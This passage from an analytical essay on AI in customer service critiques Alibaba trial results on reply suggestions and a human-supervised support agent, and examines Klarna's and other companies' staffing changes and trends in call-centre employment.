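| Fourth | 3.637 | 3.666 | +0.029 | Not significant | – |
| Top fifth | 4.008 | 3.846 | −0.162 | −0.283 | +0.121 |

The last column is the change minus the estimated effect. If the estimates are right, it shows how the ratings of similar workers without the assistant changed. The subtraction is approximate because the averages and the estimates may give different weight to workers with many chats. Without the assistant, the bottom fifth's ratings would not have rebounded, and the top fifth's would have risen further. Regression to the mean should instead raise the bottom fifth's ratings and lower the top fifth's.

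The estimated effects of use are even harder to believe, because they imply that a couple of suggested lines at the start of each chat would reverse the ranking of the top and bottom fifths. A bottom-fifth worker who used the suggestions in every chat would go from 2.2 points to 4.3, above the top fifth's starting average of 4.0. A top-fifth worker who did the same would drop to 2.5.

The likely reason is how the formula handles change over time. Ni and colleagues model a worker's rating on a given day as the sum of that worker's usual level, an effect of the day, and the effect of access to the assistant, with adjustments for workload and the kind of customer. When they split the workers into fifths, they let the effect of access differ between the groups, but not the effect of the day. To compare each fifth with workers from the same fifth who lacked the assistant, they would also have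 to let the change between the two months differ by fifth. Without that, the formula compares bottom-fifth workers who had the assistant with workers from all five groups who didn't. In that mixed group, the rebounds of unlucky workers and the declines of lucky ones largely cancel out.

Suppose, for example, that the assistant has no effect. With or without it, the bottom fifth of workers rebounds by 0.5 points and the top fifth falls by 0.5, and the average change across all workers without the assistant is zero. The formula would then wrongly attribute to the assistant a gain of 0.5 points in the bottom fifth and a loss of 0.5 in the top fifth. Comparing each fifth with the same fifth of workers without the assistant would give the correct answer of zero for both.

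Ni and colleagues write that random assignment compares top workers who had the assistant with top workers who didn't. The trial allows this comparison, but the published formula doesn't make it. The appendix gives ratings before and during the trial only for workers with access, and it compares workers with and without access in the same fifth only on workload.

*Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* describes a related problem, in which researchers who match two groups on their earlier results can sometimes create regression to the mean and so introduce the kind of bias they were trying to remove.

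This problem doesn't distort the average effects for all workers, because those compare everyone who had the assistant with everyone who didn't. But the estimates for the separate fifths mix the assistant's effect with changes that would have happened anyway. Some of the bottom fifth's gain may well come from the assistant. These workers used it about twice as much as the top fifth, and by a rough calculation luck would explain a rebound of only about 0.2 points if everyone had 37 ratings. Uneven numbers of ratings and ordinary learning could add a good deal to that, but the published figures don't show how much.

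The case for harm to top workers is weaker. The result for repeat contacts comes from the same formula, and a worker whose customers were unusually easy one month probably had unusually few come back. The evidence on switching has the same weakness. Workers handled about 2.5 chats at once in the month before the trial and about 3 during it. If the load grew most for workers with good ratings, they would have switched more and replied more slowly with or without the assistant.

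Ni and colleagues could settle this with Alibaba's existing records. For each fifth, they could subtract the change in ratings among workers without access from the change among workers with it. They could also rank workers by their ratings in the first two of the four weeks before the trial and measure the change from the last two, so that a lucky spell would not affect both the ranking and the starting point.

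*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) provides better evidence that AI can narrow gaps. It reports a randomised experiment that grouped people by education, which doesn't fluctuate from month to month. Without AI, 49.5% of the less educated participants and 64.7% of the more educated ones found the root cause of a problem in a work task. With AI, 84.1% and 88.1% did, so the gap shrank from 15 percentage points to 4. Both groups did much better with AI, and nothing suggests that it held the more educated group back.

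The small decline in quality at the US software company is also better evidence of a loss among the best workers, since it appeared among people who had more than a year's experience and not just a good month of ratings. Nobody in Alibaba's trial had worked there that long. The top fifth in the trial were well-rated beginners, who may have had as much to learn from an assistant as anyone else. Ni and colleagues advise employers to let top performers ignore the suggestions and to watch whether their service suffers. That is cheap and sensible, but the trial gives employers little reason to keep the assistant from top performers.

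## Support workers supervising an autonomous AI agent at Alibaba

Six months after the trial of its two-line suggestions, Alibaba tested an AI agent that talked to Taobao's customers by itself while a support worker supervised. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe the experiment in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (May 2026). From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 randomly selected support workers had the agent, while another 345 handled every chat themselves. The study covers 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the experiment. The workers were remote freelancers who had been in the job for about a year on average, so they were generally more experienced than those in the earlier trial.

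Alibaba developed the agent, which ran on a large language model, in May 2024. The company gave it to all its support workers the day after the experiment ended. A current version would presumably handle more problems than this one did.

### Who handled which chats

When Alibaba's simple chatbot hadn't resolved a chat, the company classified it as one the agent could take or one that needed a person. The agent could take only standard problems, which made up 5.8% of chats. Many of these were about payments. After-sales problems, which made up nearly half of all chats, went mostly to people.

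The agent first worked out the likely problem from the customer's order and earlier chats. It then asked questions to clarify the details before offering a solution from the same standard procedures the workers follow.

Each of the agent's chats had a support worker, who could watch it in a separate window and take over at any time. Workers usually had about three chats open at once, so they couldn't read everything. Alibaba therefore added two algorithms that monitored the agent's chats and could hand them to the worker. One triggered a technical escalation when the customer's request went beyond what the agent could do, for example because the customer had changed the subject. The other triggered an emotional escalation when the customer seemed frustrated or began to doubt who or what was answering. After any escalation, the worker had to finish the chat.

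Alibaba paid its workers per chat. For chats that only people could take, it multiplied this pay by a quality bonus. For chats the agent could take, it paid workers whether or not the agent had handled them, and Wang and colleagues mention no quality bonus. If there was none, how well workers stepped in when the agent needed help did not affect their pay for those chats.

### Faster chats and lower ratings

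The chats the agent could take became about 15% shorter (Wang and colleagues give the logarithmic change, 16.8%). Customers rated these chats 0.412 points lower on the five-point scale, a drop ten times as large as the average gain from the earlier suggestion tool.

Repeat contacts within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points in these chats. The rise isn't statistically significant, but the true figure could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 5 points. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, they found a significant rise of 2.5 points. The agent may well have left a few more problems unsolved.

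The chats left to people improved slightly, becoming 1.8% shorter and receiving ratings 0.091 points higher. Wang and colleagues think that workers with the agent could pay more attention to these customers because they switched away from those chats less often. However, workers usually spent more than 200 seconds per chat in other windows, and this fell by only about six seconds.

The agent also seems unlikely to have freed much of the workers' attention. It finished 3,966 chats without help, or about 13 per worker in 17 days, while a typical worker had more than 500 chats in that time. The bonus may also explain the gain, since workers had a reason to save their effort for chats in which quality affected their pay. Luck may have contributed too, and the hourly analysis gives a smaller gain of 0.058 points.

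Across all chats, the average rating rose by 0.055 points, which is not statistically significant. This result depends on the agent's small share of chats. If the gain and the loss per chat stayed the same, they would cancel out when the agent took 18% of chats, and the average would fall if it took more. But a busier agent would free more of the workers' time, so the real break-even point could be higher.

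### Most of the loss came from chats nobody took over

Wang and colleagues then compared each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start. They matched the chats on the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the customer's and worker's earlier records. The results differ greatly depending on whether and why a person took over:

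| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |

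(The lengths are again conversions from logarithms. Wang and colleagues print 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%.)

Technical escalations cost time but did no measurable harm to ratings. A customer who starts with an AI and ends with a person is therefore not bound to be unhappy. Counting the technical group as zero, the rest add up like this:

(0.086 × −0.928) + (0.123 × −0.524) + (0.350 × −0.858) = −0.08 − 0.06 − 0.30 = −0.44

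This is close to the overall fall in ratings of 0.412, and about two thirds of it comes from chats that no person took over. Even if workers had handled every angry customer perfectly, ratings would have recovered by less than a tenth of a point.

The sum is approximate because the overall figure comes from comparing workers over time, while the figures for each group come from matched chats. Customers also rated only about one chat in six, and they left ratings more often in the emotional group than in the group without escalation. Weighting the groups by the number of ratings leaves the total almost unchanged but lowers the share from chats without escalation to a little over 60%.

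A more serious weakness of the matching is that it can use only what was known at the start of a chat. Everyone in the emotional group became frustrated, but the matched human-handled chats include many customers who stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have been just as angry if a person had handled their chat, so the figure of −0.928 probably overstates the harm the agent did to them.

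For chats without an escalation, the bias should instead favor the AI. The algorithm detected no frustration in these chats and the worker saw no reason to step in, so the customers should have been easier to please than average. They still gave ratings 0.858 points lower than customers who dealt with a person. Their chats took about half as long, and they came back no more often.

Since the agent seems to have solved these problems about as well as people did, Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked the way it communicated. Customers may also have noticed that they weren't talking to a person. The paper doesn't say whether Alibaba told them the agent was an AI.

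A newer, more capable agent could lower the average rating further if customers felt the same about it. Fewer chats would exceed its abilities, so more would move from the technical group, where ratings held up, to the group the agent handles alone. If the agent had finished all the technical chats alone and customers had rated them like its other solo chats, the average rating would have fallen by about 0.82 points instead of 0.44. A newer agent may also be much more pleasant to talk to, but we can't tell from this trial.

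### Why late rescues failed

Customers in the emotional group grew frustrated while they talked to the agent. Their first messages averaged 1.7 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (extremely negative), about the same as in the other groups. By a rough calculation from the published averages, they had about seven exchanges with the agent before a person took over, compared with about three in technical escalations.

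Wang and colleagues used a newer Alibaba language model, Qwen3.5, to score what the workers wrote after taking over. Two research assistants checked a sample of 500 chats and mostly agreed with its scores. These are the averages:

| After the worker took over | Technical | Emotional | Worker stepped in first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Seeking information (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
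| Offering solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

Workers asked less and offered less when customers were already upset, but expressed as much empathy as in other chats. Empathy was low whatever the reason for the handover, with average scores between 1 (a mechanical reply) and 2 (general or template empathy). A score of 3 means empathy that fits the customer's situation.

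Wang and colleagues attribute the lower effort to learned helplessness, a psychological theory that people stop trying when they believe nothing they do will make a difference. A worker who opens a chat and finds a long, angry exchange may decide it is already too late to help.

Another possible explanation for the scores is that the worker had less left to do. After seven exchanges, the agent had probably asked most of the obvious questions and offered the standard remedy, and a worker bound by the same procedures might have had nothing better to suggest. The differences in effort are also fairly small. One message fewer in ten can hardly explain most of a drop of 0.9 points, so much of the drop was probably due to what happened before the worker joined.

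Stepping in early seems to have worked better. Chats in which the worker acted first did about 9 percentage points better on repeat contacts than emotional escalations, a gap that chance would not easily explain. The 0.4-point gap in ratings could be due to chance. But workers chose these chats themselves and may have picked customers they thought they could help, and some of the problems were technical. Alibaba could test how much timing matters by randomly varying how much frustration triggers a handover.

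A company could also assign the supervision to specialists, who would have more time to notice problems. Wang and colleagues warn that these specialists would spend their days with customers the AI had already annoyed, and might slowly lose touch with ordinary support work. Specialists would also have no chats of their own, so the improvement in those chats, if it is real, would be lost.

One chat in the paper's appendix shows a worker successfully taking over from the agent. A customer had paid 653 but got only 598 back. The agent wrote that it was "deeply sorry", checked the refund, and reported that nothing was wrong with it. The worker then took over. When the customer asked where the money was, the worker found a service fee that the customer hadn't included in the refund request and arranged to return the rest. The customer was delighted. The worker scored 2 out of 3 for empathy and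 3 out of 3 for the solution.

### Is empathy the human part of the job?

In Alibaba's trial, the human workers did badly with emotional customers, although people often assume that AI will take over routine support and leave the emotional part to humans. Recent experiments on supportive messages help to explain why. "Empathy" can mean several things, and a support worker may not be able to provide all of them.

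AI is already good at wording empathic replies. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people gave human-written replies an average empathy rating of 3.71. Replies by three models now at least two years old, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues estimated in *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026) that AI's advantage across 19 earlier results was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Training people doesn't seem to close the gap. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht found in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) that people preferred AI replies even to those of trained crisis responders.

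Humans may do worse on this measure without caring less. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 people to comfort a chatbot that described realistic troubles. The participants said they felt empathy but often failed to express it. Personalized feedback from a language model made them significantly better at expressing it, and their replies did not become more alike. Alibaba's workers, who use stock apologies, might benefit from similar training.

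In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people who described an emotional situation from their lives. An AI wrote all the replies, but participants who were told that a person had written theirs found it more empathic and supportive. Their ratings dropped if they suspected that the person had used AI. The label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared feelings and care.

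Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found much less of a penalty. Participants judged advice for a friend who might be about to break up with a partner. In the first of two experiments, correctly labelled GPT-4 advice scored 3.91 out of 5 for overall quality, while correctly labelled human advice scored 3.64. Ovsyannikova and colleagues also used outside judges, and AI kept its lead when the judges knew who had written what. The difference may be that a bystander mostly judges the text, while the person in trouble also wants somebody to care. A customer with a missing refund is closer to the person in trouble, although they probably want less emotional support than the people in Rubin's studies.

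#### Effort

People value empathy partly because it takes effort. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, one explanation for the lower ratings of messages labelled as AI is that a human has to give time and attention to another person, while a chatbot gives up nothing. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) adds that people can use human empathy to predict how close and committed somebody is likely to be in future, but not if the empathy is effortless or automated.

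A customer may reasonably want to know whether someone will chase the refund after the chat ends, and signs of effort from the support worker are some evidence that someone will.

People can misjudge how much effort went into a reply. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between accurately labelled replies from humans and GPT-4o. In the first three studies, participants chose the human 57–62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies higher and thought more effort had gone into them. The more effort people saw in a reply, the more heard they felt, especially when the reply came from a human.

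The quality of the human replies also mattered. In one study, student research assistants wrote the human replies, and the AI's replies scored 0.84 points higher on a seven-point scale of feeling heard. In the next study, the researchers selected especially good human replies, and the gap shrank to 0.21 points. A worker who sends a stock phrase therefore loses much of the advantage of being human, because the customer can see that it took little effort.

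#### Authority

Empathy also works better when the worker can do something about the problem. Customer Experience Dive reports an analysis of 35.1 million support conversations by Level AI, which sells software for analysing them. Satisfaction averaged 3.94 out of 5 when the worker explicitly acknowledged the customer's feelings, and 3.52 when they didn't. The difference was over 14% in technology and in finance, but only 1.8% in healthcare, where the worker often can't change a coverage decision or shorten a wait.

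These figures are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because Level AI estimated satisfaction from the conversations rather than by asking customers, and workers may find it easier to be kind to pleasant people. But the pattern fits the results at the meal-delivery company, where reply suggestions did little for customers whose deliveries kept going wrong.

Some experiments don't separate tact from generosity, because they put no limits on what an AI can promise. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When customers know it's AI*, showed 180 people in China and Britain real complaints about food deliveries, along with replies from either the restaurant or an AI. Before learning who wrote the replies, 66% were satisfied with the AI's apologies and 55% with the humans'. But the AI was told to consider compensation and usually offered refunds, vouchers or free meals, while the restaurants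 often made excuses. The AI didn't have to pay for these offers, so its higher ratings may reflect generosity as much as tact.

When Alibaba's AI agent hands an angry customer over to a worker who must follow the same procedures, the customer has someone new to talk to but won't necessarily get a better answer. Companies that return to human staff after relying on AI would face the same limit unless they also let those staff make exceptions.

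#### Knowing that a person is there

Two studies of customer service reach opposite conclusions about whether an AI should show empathy. The University of South Florida's *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026) summarises three experiments by Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang, including one with a live language model. When the chatbot acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions, many found this intrusive, thought the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied with the service. The same kind of empathy helped when it came from a person.

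In *No Hard Feelings* (2026), Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues had 394 people call a simulated bank's voice assistant about a missing $500 transfer. In some calls, the assistant repeatedly misunderstood them before solving the problem. In those calls, people were more satisfied with an assistant that recognised their frustration than with one that was merely polite (4.34 against 3.36), and their voices showed no rise in anger. When nothing went wrong, empathy made no difference. One of the researchers works for Hume AI, the company that makes the assistant, so the result needs independent confirmation.

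The two results may be compatible. The voice assistant was apologising for its own mistakes, and it always fixed the problem in the end. A chatbot's claim to share a customer's frustration is stranger and harder to believe than an apology. Spoken empathy may also come across differently from text. Neither study compares an AI with a human who uses the same words and has the same power to help, so neither isolates the effect of a person's presence.

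Alibaba's two trials provide some evidence about why customers gave the agent low ratings. In the chats that the agent finished alone, customers had access to the same remedies and came back no more often, so the most likely reasons for the low ratings are the agent's wording and the absence of a person. The slight rise in ratings in the earlier trial suggests that customers accept AI text when a person chooses to send it, at least at the start of a chat. Alibaba could test which reason matters by having workers read the agent's replies and send them unchanged in a random selection of chats. If ratings recovered, customers would seem to care whether a person is present. The company would then have to decide whether having a person present is worth the time the agent was supposed to save.

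## Companies that cut or froze support staff

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, became the best-known example of a business that lets an AI agent answer most of its customers. In late February 2024 it published results from the agent's first month. The agent ran on OpenAI's models of that time, and OpenAI still lists the results. The agent had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said it did the work of 700 full-time support workers and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff. Customers got an answer in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the agent to add $40 million to its profit that year.

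These figures didn't come from an experiment. According to Customer Experience Dive, customers often contacted Klarna with simple questions, such as whether they had paid. If the AI agent handles those questions and people handle the rest, equal satisfaction scores don't show that a customer would be equally happy with either. At Alibaba, where researchers compared similar chats, customers rated the AI agent's chats lower than those handled by people.

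### Two-thirds of the chats, a quarter of the work

Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained the numbers that spring in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Outside companies employed all of Klarna's support workers. Klarna had needed about 3,000 of them on average, but now needed a little more than 2,000. The $40 million was how much less Klarna now expected to pay these companies than it had budgeted.

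So the agent took 67% of the chats but only 23% of the work (700 out of 3,000). A rough calculation shows how different the two kinds of chat must have been:

| | Chats per month | Support workers needed | Chats per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken by the AI agent | 2.3 million | 700 | about 3,300 |
| Left to people | 1.15 million | 2,300 | 500 |

On these figures, a chat that went to a person took six or seven times as much work as one that went to the agent. The true ratio is probably smaller, because some of the 2,300 presumably spent their time on phone calls and emails. Even so, an employer whose AI can handle two-thirds of its cases shouldn't expect to need two-thirds fewer people.

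Klarna said in both February 2024 and May 2025 that its AI agent handled two-thirds of its chats, but it didn't say how many of those the agent finished on its own. "Handled" could include chats that a person had to take over, as happened with most of the chats that the AI agent started in Alibaba's trial.

### Klarna's own employees

Klarna's own workforce also shrank, and news reports often confuse this with the fall in support workers. Klarna had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to its share-sale filing, as reported by the news site Banking Dive. In its February 2026 results, Klarna said its workforce had shrunk by 49% since late 2022.

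The company did this mostly by not replacing people who left. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that recruitment had stopped in October 2023, while EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* dates the freeze to December and says it did not apply to engineers. Siemiatkowski also promised the remaining staff a share of the savings through faster pay rises, according to Fortune (2024). By then, Klarna had used an AI-generated version of him to present its results, which he said was to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs.

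In the filing, Klarna credits AI for its smaller workforce, but the dates don't fit that explanation very well. Staff numbers fell by 21% in 2023, before Klarna launched the agent, and the freeze was in place for at most three months of that year. Employees got ChatGPT for office work in 2023, which may have contributed a little. In a later podcast interview, Siemiatkowski gave a larger fall, from 7,000 to 3,000. That count presumably includes the roughly 800 people Klarna laid off in 2022. He had told CBS News that those layoffs were due to a change in investor sentiment and had nothing to do with AI.

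Klarna also had a reason to play up the role of AI. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in September 2025, and companies that grow while shrinking their workforce are attractive to investors.

### The return to hiring people

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight. The result was "lower quality", he said, according to Outsource Accelerator. Klarna would now make sure customers could always reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a pilot in which people work from home and choose their hours as Uber drivers do. Klarna hoped these workers would eventually replace the "few thousand" outsourced support workers it still used. It wanted students, professionals and entrepreneurs for the pilot, and later recruited some of its most enthusiastic customers.

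Klarna's agent was still handling two-thirds of inquiries that month, although many reports took the news as a retreat from AI. Klarna also told investors that customer satisfaction had remained steady, which is hard to reconcile with lower quality. By November the company had raised its claims for the agent, saying that it did the work of 853 full-time workers and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025).

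Klarna mainly changed who its human support workers would be and how it talked about them. Siemiatkowski has compared AI service to factory-made furniture, which is cheap enough for everyone and makes people value handmade furniture. By that comparison, human contact would be the "VIP experience", although he also says anyone who wants it should get it.

The pilot had not replaced the outside suppliers by early 2026. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still calls them "strategic for Klarna's operations" and describes weekly reviews with their managers and yearly visits to their sites. Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees of its own by 2030.

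### Did the service get cheaper?

The best public record of what Klarna spends on customer support is the customer service and operations line in its accounts, which also includes other costs.

| Period | Customer service and operations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million |
| 2023 | $240 million |
| 2024 | $203 million |
| First quarter of 2024 | $57 million |
| Third quarter of 2024 | $44 million |
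| First quarter of 2025 | $51 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $53 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $58 million |

The yearly figures come from Fintech Takes, which doubts that generative AI deserves most of the credit. Costs fell by $37 million in 2024, close to the $40 million that Klarna had promised, but they had fallen by even more in 2023, by $47 million, before the agent launched. Klarna already had an AI tool that helped support workers with their replies, though, so some of the earlier saving may also be due to AI.

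Costs then rose again. Klarna's third-quarter results for 2025 show an increase from $44 million to $53 million in a year, and its second-quarter results for 2026 show an increase from $51 million to $58 million. In the year to mid-2026, the number of active customers also grew by 8% and the value of their purchases by 18%, so the cost rose by about 5% per customer but fell by about 4% per dollar spent. Klarna preferred to measure the cost per transaction, which fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, according to Customer Experience Dive.

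The accounts don't separate spending on the AI agent, outside suppliers and new recruits, so nobody outside Klarna can tell whether hiring people again caused the increase. Exchange rates may account for some of it. Klarna now spends about as much on this part of the business as it did in the quarter when it launched the agent, but its revenue is far higher.

### Salesforce and the outsourcing companies

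In September 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the American business software company Salesforce, said it had removed 4,000 customer service roles because "I need less heads" (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*). That is more than five times the 700 outside workers Klarna stopped using, and the roles were Salesforce's own. Salesforce also sells AI agents for customer support and can use its own support department to advertise them, so Benioff has even more reason than Siemiatkowski to credit AI for a cut.

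Companies that supply support workers to businesses like Klarna lose income when a client needs fewer people, but they are automating anyway. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that TP, one of the largest suppliers, aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. It also reports that the chief executive of TaskUs, a competitor, has said AI agents could cut the cost of support by 25–50%. These figures are a target and a forecast rather than results, and the suppliers may not keep the savings if their clients demand lower prices.

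### How common are the cuts?

Klarna and Salesforce are famous partly because they are unusual. Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 275 customer service leaders, and only 21% said their organisation had cut support staff because of AI. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI's effect on customer service headcount* that those organisations cut their support staff by an average of 16.7% over the previous 18 months. If large and small organisations behaved alike, this comes to about 3.5% of all support workers (0.21 × 16.7%).

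The share has hardly moved since October 2025, when a Gartner survey of 321 leaders found that 20% had made cuts, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026).

Hiring freezes and transfers were more common than forced reductions. Of the 275 leaders, 45% reported a hiring freeze, 39% were moving support workers to other parts of the business, and 20% used forced reductions. In addition, 71% were moving people into different roles within support, and more than half had hired specialists to work on AI.

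#### Hiring them back

Seven per cent of the leaders said that their organisation had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. If all the rehiring took place at organisations that had cut staff because of AI, a third of those organisations had already reversed at least some of the cuts (7% out of 21%). But the earlier cuts may have had other causes, and an organisation that rehires two of the fifty people it cut counts the same as one that rehires them all.

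In February 2026, Gartner predicted that half of the companies that cut support staff because of AI would rehire by 2027, and its analyst Kathy Ross told Gibson that the new figures support this. Gartner is judging its own forecast. It also sells advice to the managers it surveys, and reports that companies cut too fast make that advice look valuable. The forecast may still be right, but the survey can't confirm it yet.

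Robert Half, a recruitment firm that profits when companies hire, gives a higher figure. In its survey of 2,000 hiring managers, about 29% of companies had rehired for roles they had eliminated. The figure was 44% for finance and much lower for customer support. Managers said they had underestimated how much people would have to check the AI's work, and that AI could not replace what long-serving staff knew about the organisation.

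Bussewitz (2026) writes in an Associated Press article that it is hard to know how often companies rehire after AI cuts, partly because they don't always announce it. Betsy Summers of the research firm Forrester told her that employers overlook "invisible work" outside the job description, such as sensing a colleague's mood or calling a quick meeting. That would explain why an AI agent can do well on the tasks a company measures but leave other work undone when it replaces staff.

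### How a freeze shuts out beginners

A hiring freeze sounds milder than a layoff, and it is for people who already have a job. But support departments lose staff all the time and normally fill many of the places with people who have little experience. Suppose a team has 100 workers, 30% of them leave each year, and the company replaces leavers with beginners:

| What the company does | Staff after a year | People laid off | Beginners hired |
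|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as usual | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Lays off 30 at once, then replaces leavers | 70 | 30 | 21 |
| Freezes hiring | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The layoff and the freeze leave the company with a team of the same size. The company still hires 21 beginners in the year after the layoff, but it hires none during the freeze. If the freeze lasts a second year, the team shrinks to 49, and its least experienced member has been there for two years.

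This can happen without anyone deciding that beginners are worth less. Even without high turnover, a hiring freeze alone can shrink a workforce by 16.7%, the average in Gartner's survey. If about 12% of the staff leave each year, that takes 18 months.

This also makes the 21% harder to interpret. More than twice as many leaders had frozen hiring as had reduced headcount because of AI, although a complete freeze nearly always reduces headcount eventually. Some freezes may be recent or partial, and some leaders may not count an unfilled vacancy as a cut. Layoff statistics also miss these vacancies, because the person who would have been hired never appears in the company's records. Payroll data that separate workers by age can reveal the missing hires.

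At the US software company, new support workers with an AI assistant reached in two months a level that had taken others eight to ten. Beginners should therefore be a better investment than before, which is a reason to keep hiring them if the company still has work for them. But an AI agent like Klarna's handles the simple questions on which beginners used to practise. Companies that cut staff or stop hiring and later change their minds will have to pay for recruitment and training again, as Ross points out, and may have lost some of the experienced people who could have taught the new staff.

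### A shrinking occupation and a growing industry

Revelio Labs, which estimates workforces largely from online professional profiles, has the broadest count of call centre jobs. In October 2026 it reported that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of its 70 quarterly readings since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and has deepened, with the steepest fall in the most recent quarter.

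The Philippines, which has more call centre workers than any other country, seems to contradict this. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, cites figures from the country's industry association that show employment rising every year from 2016 to 2025, nearly doubling to 2 million. He adds that unemployment fell between 2021 and July 2026, from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India, where outsourcing companies are also large employers.

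Both sets of figures can be correct because they count different things:

| | Revelio Labs | Slok's Philippine figures |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The world | One country |
| Jobs | Call centre work | Probably the whole outsourcing industry |
| Period | Quarterly, to 2026 | Yearly, 2016 to 2025 |

Rogelberg describes the 2 million people as call centre workers, but the figure comes from the IT & Business Process Association of the Philippines. Slok describes outsourcing as also including IT support and back-office processing. Those jobs could grow while phone and chat work stagnates. Most of the ten years came before ChatGPT, so the doubling is weak evidence of what AI has done since.

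The unemployment rates are even weaker evidence. They start in 2021, during the pandemic, when many people were out of work for reasons unrelated to call centres. They also cover the whole economy, so job losses in call centres would hardly show in Slok's data. If the Philippine industry lost 5.3% of its 2 million jobs, that would be about 106,000 people in a labour force of roughly 50 million, or 0.2 percentage points of unemployment.

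Disagreement remains about middle-income countries. Revelio Labs finds that call centre jobs there rose in step with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or declined while other white-collar work kept growing. The Philippines may be an exception, perhaps because it gains work from other countries. A count of Philippine support workers, separate from the rest of the industry, would help settle the question.

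### AI, offshoring or the end of a boom

Revelio Labs says only that the decline coincides with the rise of AI chatbots, and companies have had other reasons to cut support jobs in rich countries, including lower pay abroad. Rogelberg gives monthly wages of $243 to $1,948 for call centre workers in the Philippines and about $2,866 in the United States. Forrester expects most companies that cut staff because of AI to use the opportunity to move work to cheaper countries, so a company might announce job cuts because of AI and then hire in Manila.

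Offshoring could explain a decline that began in rich countries, but it can't easily explain a worldwide one, because a job that moves from Ohio to Manila still counts as one job. However, Revelio Labs may miss more workers in poorer countries, where fewer of them may have online profiles. If so, some of the measured decline would be jobs that moved to those countries and were no longer counted.

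The end of the pandemic boom is another possible explanation for the job losses. Companies hired more support staff when people shopped and banked online more during lockdowns, and some of those jobs were bound to go once demand settled and investors wanted profits. Klarna's 2022 layoffs were part of this correction. But such a correction should fade after a year or two, and the decline in call centre jobs has instead grown steeper. Other office jobs in middle-income countries kept growing, so a general slowdown doesn't explain the decline there.

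That comparison resembles difference-in-differences, with other office work as the control group. It is imperfect because office workers also use AI and the pandemic may have expanded call centres more than other offices. AI probably accounts for part of the decline, and most plausibly a growing part, but the figures don't allow an estimate of how much.

Slok argues that AI will eventually create support jobs. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became cheaper and people found more uses for it. Slok thinks cheaper support likewise leads companies to serve more customers through more channels.

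This can happen only if demand grows quickly enough. By Klarna's figures for 2024, the AI agent reduced the human work per customer by 23%. Klarna would then have to answer 30% more questions to keep the same number of people busy (1 ÷ 0.77 = 1.3). If questions grow in line with its customers, at 8% a year, that would take more than three years, even if the AI agent took on no more of the work in the meantime. But the agent's claimed workload rose from the equivalent of 700 full-time workers to 853.

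### Where the workers go

Siemiatkowski said that when Klarna stopped using hundreds of outsourced support workers, they moved to other clients of the same suppliers and "nobody lost their job". That may well have been true for many of them in early 2024, just after the industry's peak, but such moves become less likely with every quarter in which the whole industry shrinks.

Revelio Labs followed people in middle-income countries who left call centre work for other jobs. Only 10.8% of them reached technical support, customer success (looking after existing business clients) or software and data, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. The number of better-paid office jobs is still growing in these countries, so the difficulty for call centre workers is getting into them.

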